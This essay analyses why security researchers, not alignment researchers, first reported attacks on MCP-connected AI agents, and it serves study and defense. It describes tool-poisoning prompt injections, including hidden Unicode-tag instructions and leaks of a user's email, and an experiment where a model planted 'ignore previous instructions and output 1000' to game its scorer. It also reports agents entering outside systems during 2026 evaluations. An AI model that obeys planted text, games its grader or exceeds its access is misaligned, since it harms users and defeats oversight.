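AI safety researchers had described the general danger before Invariant Labs published anything on MCP. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, sets out the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. People at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, helped write it. One of the report's seven risk factors is "multi-agent security", and that section describes agents as vulnerable extensions of the people they act for. An attacker could use an agent to extract its user's private information, or manipulate it into doing something the user would not want. Invariant demonstrated both a few weeks later.

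Hammond and colleagues also knew of MCP and cited Anthropic's launch post as one of several very recent proposals for how agents might communicate with other systems. For safety-critical uses, they suggested more restrictive protocols, which could limit an agent's access to resources and isolate parts of a system from each other. But none of their three new experiments involved MCP, and they did not name a product that an attacker could exploit.

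Many alignment researchers publish first on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Web searches found no posts about MCP on either site from November 2024 to June 2025, but they could easily have missed some, especially posts that mention MCP only in passing.

The early academic papers on MCP were nearly all about security. Hou and colleagues filed their March 2025 survey under software and application security. Two later works, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues' *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) and *MCPGuard* (2025), cite more papers from the following months. These include *MCP Safety Audit* from April, a May paper on manipulating a model's preference between servers, and a June study of how secure and maintainable MCP servers were. Despite its title, *MCP Safety Audit* is about security exploits. These citations are weak evidence about alignment research, because both later works are about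 MCP security and would naturally cite papers on that subject.

Better evidence comes from June 2025, when Fang, Yao and colleagues urged language model safety researchers to pay close attention to MCP in *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*. They presumably thought their field was not yet doing so. Wider discussion of the risks took longer still. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity, published *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* in September 2025.

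Vulnerability researchers were the first to report attacks on working MCP clients, but not the first to warn more generally that attackers could turn agents against their users. At least five explanations for this difference are plausible.

### An outside attacker and an obedient model

In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues distinguish safety, which aims to prevent harm from a given entity, from security, which aims to prevent harm to it. In Invariant's experiments, an outsider harmed the user by misdirecting the agent, which a security researcher would recognize as a kind of theft. The model followed instructions in its context, and nothing suggested that it had a harmful goal of its own.

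According to Fang and colleagues, researchers on the safety of language models had mostly studied jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model out of its safety rules, for example to get instructions for building a bomb. Jailbreaking involves only two parties, and Fang and colleagues point out that most users and developers are not adversaries. MCP adds a third party, the service provider, who may profit from harming the other two. In their example, a medical device reports false readings for a patient so that an AI system recommends a harmful treatment. Some researchers had already tested the safety of models that use tools, but Fang and colleagues write that these tests used tools vetted in advance, which made it hard to study a hostile provider.

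This explains why the attacks looked familiar to security researchers, but it explains less about why alignment researchers said so little. Hammond and colleagues define an aligned system as one that acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person it acts for. Cursor's agent failed to meet that definition when it sent its user's email to a stranger instead of the recipient the user had named. It also did not tell the user about the change. Alignment researchers have long worried about models that deceive their users, and this one did so on a stranger's instructions in a popular product. The subject was therefore well within their field, even if it did not resemble the problems they usually studied.

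### How long a demonstration takes

An attack on an MCP client takes very little work. In *MCP*, a 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes building a server in a few lines of code, with one tool that returned a random message of the day. He connected it to Claude Desktop and added a sentence to the tool's description telling the model not to call the tool and to make a joke about compromised AI systems in a pirate's voice. Claude followed the instruction. He ran a similar demonstration, using the question "What is 1+1?", in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

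Invariant published both of its WhatsApp attacks within eight days of its first notice. Measuring how often an attack works takes longer. Fang and colleagues tested eight models on 240 combinations of 20 tasks, six attack methods and two places to plant the text (the service's description and its response). Wang and colleagues' larger benchmark followed in August 2025.

Measurements take longer than demonstrations, which explains why demonstrations came first, but not why security researchers made them. MCP had been public for four months when Invariant published its first notice, and an alignment researcher could have written a poisoned server at any time in those months. Alignment researchers also make quick demonstrations. One of Hammond and colleagues' experiments needed only a small, freely available model and 120 artificial documents.

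Vulnerability researchers probably spoke first because their field requires less evidence for a publishable result. One recorded session on a product that people use is enough, because it proves that the attack is possible and gives the vendor something to fix. A general claim about how models behave needs many trials, several models and some comparison. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with Invariant's reports, none of which gives a success rate.

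### Companies with something to sell

Security companies also had a commercial reason to publish quickly. A company selling a scanner benefits from publishing first, inventing a memorable name and calling its discovery critical. Few alignment researchers had a product to offer worried MCP users.

Some of the earliest accounts came from people without a product to sell. Hou and colleagues, at a Chinese university, had described name collisions, backdoors and several other threats to MCP before Invariant's notice. Following Rehberger's main advice didn't require buying anything. He told readers not to connect their assistants to unknown servers, to inspect the code and descriptions of the servers they used, to keep logs and to keep a person in control. He also suggested preferring servers from trusted organizations, such as GitHub. That suggestion would not have prevented the GitHub leak, which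 went through GitHub's official server.

Embrace The Red even warned readers about the scanners. Rehberger had hidden instructions in a tool description by writing them in Unicode tags, characters that a screen does not display but that Claude could still interpret. A user who inspected the description in Claude Desktop saw nothing odd, and when the user asked for the message of the day, Claude first called a different tool that the hidden text had named. According to Rehberger, some MCP scanners did not detect the trick and so gave users a false sense of security. (The trick aged badly and had no success in the framework test of July 2026.)

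Commercial interest probably affected the timing and tone of the reports, but it is a poor explanation of who noticed the problem, because people with nothing to sell noticed it at about the same time.

### A vocabulary that already existed

Security researchers had worked on prompt injection, the problem behind the first MCP attacks, for more than two years before MCP became popular. Simon Willison named it in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection attacks on databases. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form.

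Attacks on products soon followed. In 2023 OpenAI let users connect ChatGPT to outside services through plugins, which raised many of the problems that MCP would raise again. That year Rehberger published an attack that used a plugin for YouTube videos. He placed instructions in a video's transcript, so the attacker only needed the user to ask ChatGPT about the video. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analyzing the security of MCP, cites his post. Rehberger lists later exploits that involved Zapier and Microsoft's Copilot. He got Copilot to search a user's email and leak what it found.

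Rehberger connects these attacks directly to MCP. In the early days of plugins, he writes, users often had no control over a tool call, and he urged vendors to let people inspect exactly what an assistant was about to send. He also showed that the interface description of a ChatGPT Action, the successor to a plugin, could control the assistant's answer, so poisoned descriptions were possible without MCP. He thought the main difference was that MCP is dynamic, since a client discovers a server's tools while running. This reminded him of COM and ActiveX, older Microsoft technologies that let one program look up what another could do, and which he remembered as a security nightmare.

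By April 2025, security researchers already had names for most of what a hostile tool description could involve. The description was an indirect prompt injection, the agent was a confused deputy, and a malicious package update was a supply-chain attack. Both Invariant Labs and Willison classified tool poisoning as prompt injection.

The terms were public, and Hammond and colleagues used "prompt injections" in their report. But security researchers also had a series of published attacks on named products. Someone who knew that a plugin's description could steer ChatGPT had an obvious experiment to try on Claude Desktop. This explanation has the most direct support of the five, because Rehberger and Invariant both connect their work to earlier prompt-injection attacks.

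Even so, companies did not always agree that such an attack was a vulnerability. More than 14 months before his post, Rehberger told Anthropic that Claude followed instructions in invisible characters, and Anthropic did not consider this a security vulnerability. He reported the MCP version a few weeks before the post. By the time he published, Anthropic had told him only that it could reproduce the problem.

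### What alignment researchers were studying

According to Hammond and colleagues, the vast majority of AI safety research shortly before the attacks concerned a single AI system, often serving a single person, and asked whether that system was robust, understandable and aligned. Researchers were also working on ways for one AI system to oversee another. The report's bibliography includes a 2024 paper on how a developer might show that a model is not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing goals of its own. Hammond and colleagues wrote that systems of several agents had received little attention because few existed yet and even single agents raised many unsolved problems.

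Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, first posted in May 2025 and since revised. In the later version, they write that AI safety's focus on single agents has left attacks among several agents largely unexplored. They also argue that AI security research has concentrated on single models, and that traditional cybersecurity has been slow to deal with threats that arise when agents interact. Both groups of authors want to build up research on multi-agent systems, so they have some reason to stress how much others have neglected it.

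The complaint also does not quite fit the MCP attacks. Invariant attacked one agent with one user, and the servers it connected to were ordinary programs. A researcher who studied only single agents could have found the same weakness by giving the agent a hostile tool. Fang and colleagues' diagnosis fits better, because earlier tests were missing a malicious third party rather than a second AI system.

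Alignment researchers may have been busy with other questions. Scheming could do more damage in the long run than a stolen SSH key, and a field with limited staff might sensibly study it first. But this describes the field's general priorities up to February 2025. It does not show that anyone considered working on MCP that spring and decided against it.

Official bodies were also adopting the word "security". The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

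The new name is unlikely to explain who spoke first, since it came only weeks before Invariant's notice and would have given alignment researchers more reason to look at attacks on agents. A shift of this kind more likely affected what came later, when government and industry bodies adopted Invariant's terms. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, shows the same habit by treating the security of agents as distinct from other AI security issues.

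The evidence best supports two of these explanations together. The attacks resembled thefts that security researchers already knew how to describe, and their field accepts a single convincing demonstration as enough to publish. Commercial interest led them to publish sooner and publicize the attacks more. The priorities of alignment research probably mattered too, but there is less evidence for this.

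### People who belonged to both groups

The people involved were less clearly divided into vulnerability and alignment researchers than their publications were. Invariant Labs came out of ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. AgentDojo (2024), a benchmark that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer helped build, predates MCP. It gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as handling a user's email, and plants an attacker's instructions in some of the tool results. It then records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's.

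Beurer-Kellner and Fischer therefore knew how to measure an attack's success rate as academic researchers do. They could have written a benchmark paper on tool poisoning, testing several models on hundreds of cases, but chose to publish a security notification with two demonstrations. They probably wanted to reach developers and users before attackers tried the same thing, though they also had a company to promote.

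At the end of its first notice, Invariant Labs wrote that its work belonged to a broader mission to keep agents "aligned with human values and ethical principles". In the same passage, it said it wanted to advance the field of "agentic AI safety and security". Companies can easily use such language to describe themselves, but these phrases show that Invariant Labs thought of security and alignment as one effort.

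Hammond and colleagues called one part of their February report "Alignment is Not Enough", and in May Invariant Labs titled a section of its GitHub report "Why Model Alignment Is Not Enough", but their arguments were different. Invariant Labs meant that general training cannot secure every deployment. Hammond and colleagues were mainly concerned that several agents could each serve their own user faithfully and still produce a disastrous overall result. For example, two companies' agents could do exactly what their owners want and still draw the companies into a conflict that neither wanted.

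Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to Invariant's findings. Jones and colleagues (2024) used two language models to produce vulnerable computer code, a highly capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one with fewer restrictions. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the capable model did the difficult but innocent parts and the weaker model did the rest, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The GitHub leak had a similar structure, and testing each part separately would miss both problems.

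*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* lists among its contributors members of OWASP's project on the security of generative AI and researchers affiliated with MATS, a program that trains people for alignment research. They were writing a common research agenda around the time Invariant published its GitHub report.

### What the security framing handled well

The security approach was useful mainly because its best remedies did not depend on knowing why a model had obeyed. A token that covers only one repository protects the others whether the agent is confused, badly trained or malicious. Pinning does not depend on the model's judgment either. Alignment researchers trying to make the model itself resist would have had to solve a much harder problem, which later measurements show developers are still working on.

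Security researchers also plan for the worst case. A low average success rate does not reassure them, because an attacker needs only one text that works. Hammond and colleagues consider worst-case planning a natural approach to the more extreme risks from AI as well.

Treating the attacks as a security problem also made it clear who had to act. Client developers had to show the full input of a tool call, GitHub had to deal with text from strangers, and users had to limit their access tokens. "The model is not robustly aligned" would have been a reasonable description of the same sessions, but an administrator could not have acted on it.

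The experiment by Fang and colleagues shows how language-model safety methods can miss relevant attacks when researchers apply them to MCP. They used known jailbreaking methods to produce texts, which they planted in service descriptions and responses. They then judged whether an attack had succeeded with OpenAI's moderation service, which is designed to recognize harmful content. That suits a chatbot that might explain how to make a bomb, but it is much less suitable for an agent that sends a polite email to the wrong address, because the email contains nothing harmful. The service would probably have missed most of Invariant's attacks.

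Fang and colleagues, however, made recommendations close to those of the security researchers. They called for audits of MCP services, certification of the companies that provide them, and safeguards that check whether a service is harmless. They also proposed training the next generation of models to withstand attacks through MCP, possibly with new methods of alignment training. The security companies had not emphasized this last proposal.

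### What the security framing left out

A security report usually treats the model as a part that failed and moves on to protecting the system around it. The reports of April and May 2025 therefore said little about what the model had done with the planted text. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the model's behavior deserved more attention. When they asked three models directly whether a service was malicious, all three recognized every undisguised attack. But when the models met such attacks while carrying out a task, the attacks succeeded 67% of the time against Qwen3-14B, 26% against GPT-4o-mini and 10% against Doubao.

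A model can thus recognize an attack when asked about it and still comply with it while carrying out a task. Fang and colleagues' measure of success limits what these percentages can show, but Claude Sonnet 5 did the same a few times in the framework test of July 2026. A scanner or a better dialog can reduce the damage, but finding out why the model doesn't act on what it can recognize is a problem for alignment research.

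The security reports also assumed that the dangerous text comes from an outsider. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues showed that a model can write the injection itself. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on 120 artificial news articles, scientific papers, emails and social media posts that mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write movie reviews that would get the highest possible score from 0 to 10. When they told it that another language model would score the reviews, about 4% of them included a command to ignore previous instructions and output 1000, and the scorer complied. When they told it that a human would score the reviews, none included such a command.

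When asked for the lowest possible score instead, the model adapted its trick and got −1000, although none of its training texts had covered low scores. The researchers then trained it further with the scorer's marks as its reward, and the share of reviews that contained an injection rose quickly.

The researchers had put the idea into the model's training data, so the 4% is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would do this. But the experiment exposes a gap in some of the defenses against poisoned tools. Several use a second model to check the first, for example by scanning text for hidden instructions or judging whether a tool call is safe. A designer who worries only about outsiders will distrust web pages and tool descriptions but trust the agent's own words. If the agent can write an injection, the checking model must treat the agent's words as untrusted too.

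Some incidents in 2026 involved no text from an attacker. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had entered outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation scored them. A scan for poisoned descriptions would have found nothing in such a case. Limiting what an agent can reach is still the right kind of protection, because it does not depend on where a harmful action starts, but here the laboratories' limits did not hold. Under Hammond and colleagues' distinction, this was a safety failure for the laboratories, whose systems caused the harm, and a security failure for the organizations that the agents entered.
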